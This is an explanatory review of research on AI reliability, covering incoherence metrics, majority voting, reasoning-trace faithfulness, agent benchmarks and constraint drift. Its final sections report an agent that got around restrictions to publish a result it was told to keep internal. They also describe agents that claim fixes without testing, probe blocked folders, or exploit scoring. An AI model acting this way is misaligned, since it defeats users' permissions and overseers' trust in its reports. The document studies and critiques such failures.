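Anthropic's *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) uses this split to define incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance:

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

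The first model has an incoherence of 0% and the second has 100%. The paper reports that failures became more incoherent as models reasoned longer or took more actions. The effect of model size varied by experiment, and in several settings larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. The paper concludes that future AI failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

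Incoherence can rise while a model improves, because it is a share of the remaining error. For multiple-choice questions, one can write an answer as a list with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, and apply the same formula to each entry. If a model picks the right option with probability p and otherwise always picks the same wrong one, then

- the total error is 2(1 − p);
- the squared bias is 2(1 − p)²;
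- the variance is 2p(1 − p).

Dividing the variance by the total error gives an incoherence of p, the model's accuracy. A model that improves from 20% to 80% accuracy on such a question makes a quarter as many mistakes, but its incoherence also rises from 20% to 80%. An increase in incoherence is therefore worrying only if the variance has also grown, so papers should report both incoherence and variance.

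When models choose how long to reason, a correlation between longer traces and incoherence doesn't show that the extra reasoning caused the incoherence, because confusion could cause both.

Varying results also do not prove that a system lacks a consistent aim. A burglar who tries a different door each night may get in on some nights and not others while wanting the same thing every night. Incoherence measures how much a system's behavior varies, so conclusions about its goals require further evidence.

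Questions with a right or wrong verdict allow a simpler split that doesn't need the ratio. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), which tests medical reasoning from patient records, takes the cases where all of a model's attempts agree and separates those with the right verdict from those with a wrong one. The share of cases in the first group is pass^k. The second group consists of stable mistakes, which a user could not detect by asking again.

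The benchmark calculates these shares only from cases where every attempt produced a gradable verdict. It therefore leaves out a case that a model got right three times and failed to answer once, instead of counting it as a failure. This can make a model that often fails to give a verdict look more reliable than it is.

### Sampling, server load and rewording

Variation between answers has at least three separate causes, and each requires a different test.

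Random sampling is the easiest source of variation to control when a provider lets users set the temperature. Comparing repeated runs at temperature 0 with runs at a higher temperature shows how much variation remains without random sampling.

Some of the remaining variation can come from rounding. Server load affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and that order can change the rounded total. Suppose a machine rounds every result to a whole number. Adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, which rounds to 1, so the total is 1,001. Real hardware makes much smaller rounding errors.

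To isolate this cause, a researcher would keep the temperature at 0 and vary only the batch size. Potatmitis and colleagues didn't run this test. They name batching as one possible explanation for their results, along with other infrastructure differences, randomness built into the prompting strategies, and token routing in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their components. An ordinary customer can't run the test either, because the provider controls the batches.

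Rewording changes the question, so even a model with no randomness in its answers could give one answer to the original wording and a different answer to the new one. In the test by Jiang and Zhai, rewording the largest problems lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy at high effort from 94% to 65%, a weakness that repeating the original wording would not have revealed.

A sound design therefore includes several versions of each question and several runs of each version. Differences between the versions' averages measure sensitivity to wording, and differences within a version measure variation between runs. Humanity's First Exam collects both kinds of data, but family pass^4 alone can't show whether a failure came from the wording or from variation between runs.

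### How uncertain is a score on 30 problems?

AIME has 30 problems a year across its two exams, so each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. If a model solves 24 in one run, its score is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 90%. Another model that solves 27 scores 10 points higher, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

Some of this uncertainty comes from the model's randomness and the rest from the choice of problems. Let p be the model's chance of solving a given problem, and let n be the number of problems. The variance of a single-run score is

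average of p(1 − p) / n + variance of p across problems / n.

Repeating the test shrinks the first term but not the second. Suppose a model always solves 20 of the 30 problems, solves another eight half of the time, and never solves the last two. Its average score is 80%. The table shows the standard error of its score in percentage points:

| | One run | Average of 64 runs |
|---|---|---|
| From the model's randomness | 4.7 | 0.6 |
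| From the choice of problems | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Combined | 7.3 | 5.6 |

Drawing 64 responses per question, as DeepSeek does, therefore gives a precise estimate of how a model does on those 30 problems, but a much less precise estimate of how it would do on next year's exam. At 80% accuracy with one run per question, a 95% margin of error of ±3 percentage points requires about 680 different problems.

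When two models take the same test, comparing them problem by problem can reduce the uncertainty, because both face the same easy and hard problems. Averaging over runs helps reduce the uncertainty that remains. But two models that differ by only one or two problems out of 30 often still can't be ranked.

Estimating a model's success rate on a single question takes many runs. If the model is right four times out of four, its true success rate could still be as low as 47%, since a model with that rate would get four right in a row 5% of the time. At the same level of confidence, 30 successes out of 30 rule out rates below about 90%, and it takes 299 in a row to rule out rates below 99%.

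## Majority votes and reasoning that contradicts its answer

Running a model repeatedly can improve its answers as well as measure their consistency. Majority voting samples several answers and returns the most common one. Wang and colleagues introduced it in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), and it needs no extra training, human labels or second model. Mehta (2026) recounts in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* that voting over 40 samples raised accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%.

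### When a vote helps

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model gives the right one with probability p on each of five independent runs. The vote is right if at least three runs are right, which has probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

The vote is right 68% of the time if p is 60%, and 32% of the time if p is 40%. With 101 samples, these figures become about 98% and 2%. Voting makes the model more consistent on both questions, but more accurate only where the right answer was the most common one. On a benchmark with equal numbers of 60% and 40% questions, average accuracy would stay at 50%.

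The gain therefore depends on how a model's errors are distributed. The two models compared earlier both have 90% accuracy. Taking the majority of five votes would raise model B, which can get any question wrong, to about 99%, but would not help model A, which always fails the same questions.

Agreement between runs measures how stable an answer is, and a stable answer can be wrong. If a model misreads a question and gives the same wrong answer on 95% of runs, five runs will all agree on that answer 77% of the time. In Mehta's example, someone who earns $12 an hour babysits for 50 minutes. A single run gave the correct answer, $10, but five runs gave $10, $12, $12, $12 and $10, so the vote returned $12. Rules that end a trace when successive answers agree can also accept a stable wrong answer.

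### Votes across different models

Polling several different models may not solve this problem, because they often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this overlap, because good models would all give the right answer and all be marked wrong.

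*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that fifteen models voting together got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, and the paper concludes from this that the models collectively know the answer. That inference is weak, because if each question has four options, 15 blind guesses would include the right one 98.7% of the time.

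A standard formula, which *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) applies to voting, shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of extra voters. Let N be the number of voters, p each voter's chance of being right, and ρ the average correlation between two voters' correctness. The variance of the share of right votes is

p(1 − p)/N · (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

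This equals the variance for N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent voters. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten models judging other models' output, which makes the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. *Odds Law* (2026) points out that at a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten independent ones.

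A majority vote can still reach the right answer when the effective number of voters is small. For questions with two answers, *Odds Law* proves that a very large vote fails only on those where each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose each voter has a 70% chance of being right on four fifths of the questions and a 40% chance on the rest. A very large vote would get the first group right and the second wrong, and adding voters would not raise its accuracy above 80%. If the chance on the harder questions were 55%, a large enough vote would get both groups right, even though the voters' errors would still be correlated.

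When there are more than two possible answers, the result of a vote also depends on whether the wrong answers coincide. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues that agreement between models can outperform process reward models, and bases its predictions partly on the probability that mistaken models give the same wrong answer. When their answers differ, a fairly small group of correct models can win the vote. Voting should therefore be more useful for problems with many plausible wrong answers than for multiple-choice questions with one tempting wrong option.

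### A vote that corrected nothing

In *Scaling Reasoning Depth Reveals Three Tiers of Failure in Multi-Model Mathematical Deduction*, a small study for an ICLR 2026 workshop, Rathva (2026) tested voting across three reasoning models. Each model attempted the same 15 competition problems once, for 45 traces. The vote corrected no errors and turned one right answer into a wrong one.

The main reason was probably the 4,096-token cap. Only 12 of the 45 traces finished on their own, and 11 of those were right. Each model solved only three or four problems, and a vote can't recover an answer that no model has reached. The study therefore provides little evidence about how voting performs when models have enough tokens to finish.

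Rathva attributes 8 of 11 errors to the cap and 2 to reasoning mistakes that the models shared. With only 11 errors, the 95% interval for the proportion due to shared mistakes runs from 2% to 52%. On one problem, all three models made the same invalid step and answered 196 instead of 756. Rathva classifies such errors as coming from finished traces, which conflicts with the count of only one wrong answer among the 12 finished traces.

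The models also checked one another's solutions in 90 attempts, none of which recovered a correct answer. On the one problem that all three had solved, the checks rejected all three solutions.

### Committed and persistent failures

If a model makes the same mistake on every run, a majority vote will select it. Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, try to detect this from a single chain. In what they call a committed failure, the model settles on a wrong approach early. (In the theory of stopping, "commitment" means a probability of being correct.) In the other kind, persistent uncertainty, the model never settles on an approach, so its runs should disagree.

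At each step, the researchers used the model's probabilities for the next token to calculate five measures of uncertainty. These included the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens and the entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is high when many tokens are plausible. They took the average and maximum of each measure over the first 128 tokens, over longer stretches up to 2,048 tokens, and over the whole chain. For each stretch, a simple classifier used these ten numbers to predict whether the answer was wrong. The researchers classed failures as committed if an early stretch predicted them better than the whole chain did, and as persistent if the whole chain predicted them best.

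Of 23 combinations of model and benchmark, 14 were committed and nine persistent. Thoria and colleagues report that their predictions held in all 14 committed cases and six of the nine persistent ones, or 20 in total. But the 14 committed cases are weak support for the predictions, because a combination counted as committed only if an early stretch had predicted better. Choosing the best of several stretches also makes an apparent advantage more likely to arise by chance. The average advantage was only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, and in most of the 14 cases the confidence interval included zero.

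The evidence for the link to voting comes from three models that each answered the GPQA Diamond questions 15 times. Agreement among the 15 answers predicted errors much better than the signals from a single chain, scoring about 0.78 compared with about 0.42 on the same scale. This was true even for Gemma 4 31B, whose failures were classed as committed, so agreement should have been misleading. Adding the single-chain signals to agreement raised the score by 0.026 for Gemma and by 0.035 and 0.045 for the two models with persistent failures. The theory would suggest a larger gain for Gemma than for the other two, but none of the gains is clearly different from zero.

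The signals may still help decide when a vote is unnecessary. Skipping the vote on the 30% of questions where Gemma seemed most certain would have missed none of its 20 wrong votes. For a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, skipping up to 20% would have missed no wrong votes.

### Four models on 100 problems

Mehta tested voting with 1, 5 and 20 samples on 100 GSM8K problems, and also asked whether the models' reasoning was faithful, meaning that it reflected the process that produced the answer. As a test, he asked each model for the answer without any reasoning. He scored a chain as faithful if its answer differed from this direct answer, on the grounds that the reasoning must have made a difference. These are the results, in percent:

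| Model | Accuracy with 1 / 5 / 20 samples | Chains scored as faithful with 1 / 5 / 20 samples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78 / 90 / 86 | 54 / 51 / 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78 / 74.3 / 74.3 | 27 / 89 / 66 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81 / 86 / 83 | 26 / 21 / 22 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98 / 99 / 98 | 44 / 48 / 54 |

Mehta concludes that voting helps some models and harms others, but only one of the eight changes in accuracy is statistically significant, GPT-5.2's gain with five samples. Even if voting had no effect, there would be about a one-in-three chance of at least one significant result in eight comparisons.

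The low starting scores are also suspicious, because Brown and colleagues measured 95.1% on GSM8K for Qwen3-4B, a far smaller model. Mehta's software took the last number in a response when it found no clearly marked answer, so some errors may be misread answers. Voting can correct such errors without improving any reasoning.

Claude's jump in faithfulness from 27% to 89% is probably an artefact too. Mehta scored each chain separately, so sampling more chains should make the average more precise without changing it systematically. A score of 74.3% is also impossible on 100 problems, which suggests that some results were missing. Chains sampled separately cannot affect one another, which counts against Mehta's explanation that Claude overthinks when it has to produce several.

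Even a sound measurement of this kind would be hard to interpret, because a model might solve a simple sum with or without written steps, and the steps could still describe how it reached the answer.

### Answers that don't follow from the reasoning

A majority vote compares only final answers, so it can't detect when an answer contradicts its reasoning trace. Rathva found a clear example after raising the token cap to 8,192 on one problem. QwQ-32B tested its candidate answer, 34, and correctly showed that it was wrong, but submitted it anyway with 505 tokens left. The right answer was 797. Another model given the same problem rejected its candidate after a similar check. One case can't show how common the failure is.

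*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examines far more traces, from a counting task. The researchers read all 697 traces that ended in failure. In 55, the model calculated a number that never appeared in its response. In another 140, it kept recounting until it ran out of tokens, sometimes after reaching and abandoning the correct number. The visible reasoning rarely produced the number the model returned, even when that number was right.

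*The Metacognitive Bottleneck* (2025) tested reasoning models on Japanese riddles and searched the traces of their wrong responses for the right answer. The right answer appeared in 5% to 39% of these traces, depending on the model. These figures count any mention of the right answer, even if the model only listed it as a possibility and never endorsed it.

Models also reach right answers through flawed reasoning. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 traces that contained an error but ended correctly. In eight, the model fixed the error or made it while exploring an approach. Seven had errors in side claims, and seven had calculation errors too small to change the conclusion. Only two lacked a valid argument for the answer. One of these was about how a mute changes the frequency of a violin's vibration. The model correctly answered that it goes down, but its explanation was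 about the amplitude.

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), the mismatch is much more common. Very small models trained on synthetic arithmetic problems gave invalid traces for 31.6% of their correct answers to the hardest problems. Other models, trained on traces that belonged to different problems, never wrote a valid trace but still solved 82% of problems of familiar kinds. This shows that training can produce correct answers alongside meaningless reasoning. However, the models were about the size of GPT-2, a model from 2019, so the rates probably don't apply to current reasoning models.

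### Changing the reasoning to test the answer

Researchers can test whether an answer depends on the reasoning before it by altering the reasoning and letting the model continue. Two studies from early 2026 did this and seem to disagree about how easily an error misleads a model.

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine open-weight reasoning models on mathematics, science and logic problems that all nine had solved. They cut each model's own trace at five points, made one of seven changes, and sampled eight continuations. The changes included a wrong step, a false mathematical fact and an unrelated paragraph from Wikipedia. In most cases nearly all the models recovered, meaning that at least five of the eight continuations were right. Changes early in the trace did more damage, and the smallest model, with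 1.5 billion parameters, recovered least often.

In Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), *Fragile Thoughts*, the models received the first few steps of a GSM8K solution and had to finish it. The table shows accuracy in percent when these steps were correct and when one contained a calculation error:

| Model | Correct steps | One calculation error |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80 | 22 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95 | 39 |
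| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 | 61 |
| GPT-4o mini | 98 | 73 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99 | 92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98 | 99 |

In one example, the supplied steps said that 42 + 14 = 54. GPT-4o mini halved 54 and answered 27 instead of 28.

The disagreement mostly concerns small models, since none of the large models lost more than 8 points from the calculation error. Size alone doesn't explain it, because an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on R1's outputs recovered on 94.0% of problems in one of von Recum and colleagues' tests, while the ordinary Llama model of the same size lost 35 points in the other study. Training on long reasoning traces probably teaches a model to check earlier steps.

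The tasks also differ. A model that receives a partial solution from a user may treat its numbers as given, whereas von Recum and colleagues' models continued their own reasoning. A GSM8K solution has only a few steps, so little else in it can contradict a wrong number. A long trace often repeats information, and *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) suggests this is why models can still reach the right answer after researchers alter one important step. Finally, von Recum and colleagues counted a problem as recovered even if three of the eight continuations were wrong.

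Expressions of doubt seem to help recovery. They normally made up about 15% of sentences and rose sharply after most of the changes. The exception was paraphrasing the trace so far, which cut them to below 8% and lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change. When an unrelated passage was inserted early in the trace, adding "Wait" after it raised recovery on logic problems by 20.5 points. But Lotfi and colleagues improved heavily quantized models by making such words less likely, so the best amount of doubt depends on the model.

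Recovery can also be expensive. The Wikipedia paragraph lengthened the reasoning by 53% to 665%, depending on the model.

When a model answers correctly despite an error inserted into its reasoning, it may have noticed the error and corrected it, or its answer may never have depended on the altered step. Some earlier tests of faithfulness count an unchanged answer as a sign that the reasoning wasn't needed. Reading what the model writes after the error helps distinguish the two cases, because a model that writes "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and recalculates has responded to the error.

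### Influences that a trace leaves out

A trace can be logically valid and still omit what determined the answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* cites a well-known April 2025 study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic for the finding that a model's written reasoning may leave out important influences on its answer.

The usual test of a reasoning trace's faithfulness is to add a hint to the question, such as a suggested answer, and check whether the trace describes the hint's influence when it changes the model's answer. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that R1 did so in 59% of such cases, compared with 7% for a non-reasoning DeepSeek model. Reasoning training may therefore make traces more informative, though they remain far from complete.

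*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a later study, compares the trace with the answer a user sees in 10,506 cases where a misleading hint influenced one of 12 open-weight reasoning models. The models mentioned the hint only in the trace in 55.4% of cases, only in the visible answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%, which leaves 32.3% where they mentioned it in both. The hint therefore appeared in the trace in about 88% of cases but in the visible answer in only about 33%.

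These rates depend heavily on the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment with logic puzzles in which R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Omissions also occur without a planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary prompts, though less often in reasoning models.

### Checking an answer by reading the trace

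Many users can't do this check because products such as ChatGPT often hide the intermediate steps, as *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) notes. They see only the explanation in the response, which is much less likely than those steps to mention a misleading influence.

A reader with the full trace should first compare its last result with the final answer. This catches lost results and ignored refutations like QwQ's, even when the reader can't follow every step. Checking the whole argument requires closer reading, because similar-looking traces can support opposite answers. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), when a model gave opposite answers to the same question under two conditions, the two traces were still 96% as similar as traces that led to the same answer. Changing a single word can reverse a conclusion without changing the similarity score much.

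Finding a serious error in a model's reasoning is a good reason to doubt its answer, but it doesn't prove the answer wrong. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a panel of models looked for errors in one model's traces on AIME 2026. The panel flagged an average of 2.31 fatal errors per trace when the answer was wrong and 0.17 when it was right. Since the model was right 80% of the time, about 23% of the flagged fatal errors were in traces that ended in a correct answer.

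Finding no error is weaker evidence, partly because readers miss errors. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people's trust in a model depended mainly on whether they agreed with its answer, even when the reasoning was flawed. Those who missed an error trusted the model almost as much as people who read a correct explanation. Omitted steps were the hardest errors to notice.

A reader can reduce this problem by listing the facts and steps the answer requires before reading the trace, then looking for each one in it. For many mathematical problems, the reader can also test the answer without relying on the trace by substituting it back into the original question.

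## Evidence from agents and systems in use

An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as a web browser or a booking system, over many steps. A model that only writes text can correct a mistake before it answers, but an agent that cancels the wrong booking has already changed the database, and its later steps start from the changed version. An agent can't undo some actions, such as sending an email.

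To decide when to stop, an agent must judge whether its task is finished, whether it is impossible, and whether the user has authorised the next step. It can stop too early, such as by reporting a bug as fixed without running the tests, or continue too long, such as by looking for another way into a folder the user has deliberately blocked it from opening.

### How to measure an agent's reliability

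Most agent benchmarks report a success rate from one run of each task. At Princeton University, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured four further properties, which they took from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- Consistency is how alike repeated runs of a task are in their results, in the agent's actions, and in the time and money it uses.
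- Robustness is accuracy under altered conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, with a maximum of 1. The researchers reworded the instructions, made tools fail and changed data formats.
- Predictability is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the agent's stated confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure.
- Safety is 1 − v·s, where v is the share of tasks on which the agent broke a rule and s is the average severity of those violations, from 0 to 1.

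The overall score is the average of the first three. It excludes safety because averaging would hide rare but catastrophic failures. The safety score also partly hides them, since an agent that causes the worst possible harm on 1% of tasks still scores 0.99.

The consistency of results on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. With five runs, five successes score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because every run has the same result. Of the two 90%-accurate models compared in the first section, model A, which always fails the same questions, would score 1. Model B, which can fail any question, would score 0.64 over many runs.

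The group tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. It used 165 tasks from GAIA, which require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. It also used 26 of the 50 τ-bench tasks that simulate requests to an airline's customer service, leaving out 24 in which other researchers had found errors. Each model attempted every task five times under normal conditions and rated its own confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing.

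### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

Over two years of releases, accuracy rose steadily on both τ-bench and GAIA, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Consistency of results stayed low for all the models. From run to run, agents chose similar kinds of action but took them in different orders.

Most models handled failing tools and changed data formats well. Rewording the instructions caused more problems, especially on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the effect is smaller on τ-bench because only a few sequences of actions make sense there, whereas a slightly different reading of a GAIA question can lead to an entirely different web search.

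Newer models gave confidence ratings closer to their actual success rates, but the ratings improved less at distinguishing successes from failures. On τ-bench, excluding the tasks on which a model was least confident raised accuracy no more than excluding tasks at random for most models. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. The newest models also broke fewer rules on τ-bench, where wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation.

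The measures are less independent of accuracy than the researchers claim. If a model succeeds on a share p of tasks and always states p as its confidence, its predictability is 1 − p(1 − p). That is 0.75 at 50% accuracy and 0.91 at 90%, even though the stated confidence does not distinguish the tasks it will fail from the ones it will complete. A model that improves from 50% to 90% accuracy should therefore gain some predictability automatically, which makes the small gains on GAIA more disappointing.

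Consistency can fall as accuracy rises. A weak model that fails a task all five times scores 1 for consistency, while a better model that succeeds three times out of five scores 0.04. This could help explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest instead that larger models have more ways to solve a task.

The comparison between models is also flawed because the researchers set the temperature to 0 where they could, but reasoning models don't offer that setting and ran with their default randomness. If this made them less consistent, the results understate progress, because newer models are more often reasoning models. The effect may be small, since Potamitis and colleagues found that lowering the temperature did not reduce variation between runs.

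Errors in a benchmark can also make a model look less reliable than it is. When an answer key is wrong, an agent that confidently gives the correct answer appears overconfident. Removing the 24 flawed τ-bench tasks raised predictability scores for almost every agent. But only 26 tasks remained, each worth nearly 4 percentage points of accuracy, so small differences between models on τ-bench mean little.

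### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows how much less an agent can do when users require a higher success rate. METR, a research non-profit, measures how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. For each model, it then fits a curve that gives the probability of success at each task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. It measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can manage, not how long the agent works.

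| Model | Set of tasks | 50% success | 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | newer | 4 minutes | 37 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | original | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | newer | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes |

The tasks a model can complete 80% of the time are shorter than those it can complete 50% of the time, by a factor of about 6 for GPT-4, 11 for Opus 4.5 and 14 for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.5 set a record for task length at 50% success, but its task length at 80% was 27 minutes, below the 32 minutes of an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Opus 4.5 did better than earlier models on long tasks but was no more dependable on short ones.

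These estimates are rough. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. When METR (2026) re-estimated horizons on the newer tasks, Opus 4.5's rose by 11% and GPT-5's by 55%. The figures for GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 are from February 2026, before METR corrected a mistake in its calculations.

Even 80% success would be too low for many uses. Extending the curve for Opus 4.5, with task length on a logarithmic scale, gives a horizon of about 7 minutes at 90% success and about 7 seconds at 99%. The 99% figure mostly reflects the shape of the curve, since a few failures on very short tasks could change it greatly. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, partly because they would require many more short tasks and would be sensitive to any broken ones. It expects them to follow a similar trend to horizons at lower success rates. Between GPT-4 and Opus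 4.6, though, the 50% horizon grew more than 200-fold and the 80% horizon about 100-fold.

A model can succeed consistently on some tasks near its 50% horizon and fail consistently on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, which places it between models A and B. A user could have relied on it for only about a third of these tasks.

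METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and agents do much worse when evaluators judge their work as a whole. The tasks are also becoming too easy, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the newer set as nearly saturated. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, it also added a warning that measurements of horizons above 16 hours are unreliable. An 80% horizon is shorter than a 50% horizon, so the existing tasks can measure it for longer.

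### Agents that plan instead of acting

Agents can also fail by relying on their own reasoning when they should be checking results. In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that an agent must fix by editing code. They use "overthinking" to mean relying on internal reasoning instead of feedback from the environment, rather than reasoning past a correct answer. Some agents wrote long plans and carried out little of them. Others issued several dependent actions at once without waiting to see whether the first had worked, or stopped too early because they predicted the outcome instead of testing it.

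Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 4,000 runs for overthinking on a scale from 0 to 10, without being told whether each run's fix had worked. Its scores agreed closely with those of four human experts, but the comparison covered only 20 runs. Reasoning models averaged 3.5 and other models 2.2. Each additional point on the scale was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower for reasoning models and 16 percentage points lower for the others.

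This correlation doesn't show that overthinking caused the failures. Smaller models had higher overthinking scores, and a weak model might plan badly but fail for other reasons. An agent that gets stuck may also start planning because nothing else has worked.

More reasoning did not make this kind of overthinking worse. OpenAI's o1 had an average overthinking score of 2.8 at low reasoning effort and 2.4 at high effort, a small difference given that scores varied by about 3 points from run to run.

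The researchers also tested whether the score could help choose between attempts. They ran o1 several times at low effort and kept the attempt with the lowest overthinking score:

| Method | Problems solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Low effort, one attempt | 21.0% | $400 |
| Low effort, chosen from two | 27.3% | $800 |
| Low effort, chosen from three | 30.3% | $1,200 |
| High effort, one attempt | 29.1% | $1,400 |

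Choosing at random between two attempts would solve 21.0% on average, so the score helps identify which attempt succeeded. The last two rows are too close to rank. The costs cover only o1's attempts, and the added cost of having Claude read each one would reduce the saving.

The largest improvement came from changing the software around the model. When o1 at high effort could call tools through its built-in interface instead of writing commands as text, its success rate rose from 29.1% to 47.7% and its overthinking score fell from 2.4 to 1.1. On another benchmark, the same change raised its score only from 36% to 41%. An agent benchmark therefore measures a combination of model and software. Rabanser and colleagues used only one software setup per benchmark and acknowledge that other setups could give quite different reliability scores.

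### Constraints lost over several turns

Users often give an assistant its instructions a few at a time. If someone says early in a conversation that Bob can't come on Tuesday, a schedule written six messages later should still not include him that day. *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (Kawada, 2026) tested this with DRIFT-Bench, a set of 816 logic puzzles, scheduling problems and seating plans. Each has 4 to 10 turns, and each turn adds one to three constraints. Any answer that satisfies all the constraints counts as correct.

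Software keeps a running list of the constraints, and a logic solver checks it after every turn. The error is a contradiction if no arrangement could satisfy every constraint, and drift if one could but the model's answer breaks a constraint. A program that checks only whether the constraints can all be satisfied would miss drift.

Kawada also tested a repair method that tells the model which check failed and allows up to two more attempts. When the constraints conflict, it shows the model a minimal conflicting set. The figures are percentages:

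| Model | Accuracy, best method without repair | Accuracy with repair | Remaining errors due to drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.2 | 30.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 31.4 | 38.2 | 98.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 53.7 | 68.7 | 99.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 54.0 | 62.7 | 99.9 |

Even with repair, accuracy fell steeply as constraints accumulated. For gpt-oss-120b, it went from 93% on the first turn to 40% on the tenth.

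Kawada concludes that models rarely contradict themselves but forget what they have agreed to. The design partly explains why contradictions were rare. Every problem has a solution at every turn, so the list of constraints can become contradictory only if the software or the model records one wrongly.

The evidence for forgetting is also weak, because a seating plan with eleven constraints is harder to solve than one with two, even for someone who remembers them all. One of the methods without repair gave the model the written list of constraints. If forgetting were the main problem, this should have helped a great deal, but it changed accuracy by at most about 3 points and lowered it for two of the four models. A better test would give a model all the constraints in one message and compare its accuracy with that on the last turn of a conversation.

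*Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) separates forgetting a constraint from breaking it more directly, using a different benchmark with the similar name DriftBench. Models develop a proposal over six turns and must restate the constraints they were given near the end. The main measure counts cases in which a model restates them with at least 80% accuracy but still breaks one. As the title indicates, such cases occur. A reminder might not help a model that can already restate the constraint.

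In other cases, a reminder is enough. *Drift No More* (2025) describes a conversation in which Llama 3.1 8B began to exceed its word limit as conflicting style instructions accumulated. It kept to the limit again as soon as the user repeated the original constraints. GPT-4.1 never exceeded the limit in the same conversation. This is a single example, and a word limit is much easier to obey than a ten-turn seating plan.

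### Exceeding authority

An agent that works alone for hours can also stop following its instructions. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company paused internal use of a model built for very long tasks after the model took unapproved actions. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying.

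In one case, OpenAI had told the model to share a result only inside the company, but the task's public instructions were for participants to publish. The model wrongly followed the public instructions and got around its restrictions to publish the result.

An agent can exceed its authority without losing a correct answer, and vice versa. For example, it can complete its task correctly by doing something it was told not to do. A grader can detect a lost answer with an answer key, but detecting an unauthorised action requires knowing what the user permitted.

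The theory of stopping described earlier doesn't cover this case. Under that theory, an agent should continue whenever further work raises the chance of success enough to be worth the effort. An agent that follows this rule will continue past a restriction if doing so makes success more likely, unless the calculation also includes a limit on what it may do. Greater persistence could therefore raise both an agent's success rate and the number of rules it breaks.

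A benchmark that checks only the end result would count an unauthorised success as a success. METR tries to avoid one version of this problem, in which an agent scores highly by exploiting the scoring system instead of doing the task. Software and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people review them before METR settles the scores.

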